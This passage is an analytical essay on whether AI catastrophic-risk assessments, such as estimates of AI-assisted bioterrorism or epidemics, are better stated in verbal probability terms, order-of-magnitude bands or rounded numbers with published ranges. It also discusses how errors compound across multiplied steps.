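Some researchers avoid numbers because they think the evidence can't support them. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* states its judgements about each step of a biological attack in terms from the UK government's probability yardstick, which intelligence analysts use to give words such as "likely" standard meanings. The paper explains that numbers would make very uncertain judgements look objective.

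Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use the same yardstick with an explicit chain of factors. For terrorism, they multiply the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of an attack, but assess each factor in words. They think AI help with planning would likely increase both rates, and see a "realistic possibility" that it would make attacks more severe. They don't assign factors for loss of control over AI because they think doing so would create "false precision".

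Verbal ratings like these can't be multiplied to get a risk because, as Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge, they describe the chance that a factor will rise, not how far. A 1% rise in attempts and a tenfold rise could both be "likely", which on the yardstick means a probability of roughly 55% to 75%. The ratings can show which factors deserve attention, but not whether the total risk is above a limit.

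The yardstick is also too coarse for rare disasters. Its lowest category, "remote chance", covers everything up to about 5%. Both of Righetti's estimates, 0.15% and 1.0%, fall within it, so AI could make an epidemic about seven times as likely without changing the category.

Bands that each span a factor of ten suit such risks better. According to GovAI's report, many specialists assess terrorism risk with semi-quantitative analysis by preference, combining rough numbers with qualitative judgement. Ziosi and colleagues also point to Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), who adapted systematic risk analysis methods from nuclear power and aviation to AI. These methods can use bands where precise figures aren't available.

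But an analyst should put only the final result into a band, not each step. Replacing a number with the middle of its band can change it by a factor of up to about 3.2. If five steps were all off by that much in the same direction, their product would be off by a factor of more than 300. Band edges are also arbitrary. With a boundary at 1%, estimates of 0.9% and 1.1% fall into different bands, while 1.1% and 9% share one.

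The main argument for using numbers is that words can hide disagreement. One reader might take "very low" to mean one chance in a thousand, while another takes it to mean one in a million, and both could approve the same report. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. The words alone don't show whether the company thought the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

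Outsiders can still check the reasoning behind a verbal rating. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, and expected the company to revise the published text in line with its updated review. But a reviewer can't change one assumption and recalculate the rating, as readers can with Righetti's model.

Numbers are less likely to mislead when analysts round them and publish the range and the inputs. For example, "about 1%, but possibly 0.15% or 13%" is better than the published 1.05%, which suggests much more accuracy than the model has. If a credible range lies entirely on one side of a limit, the estimate can reasonably settle whether the system meets that limit. Righetti's estimate could settle this only for a limit below 0.15% or above 13%. For any limit in between, the people responsible for the release have to decide how much weight to give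 the possibility that the true risk exceeds it.
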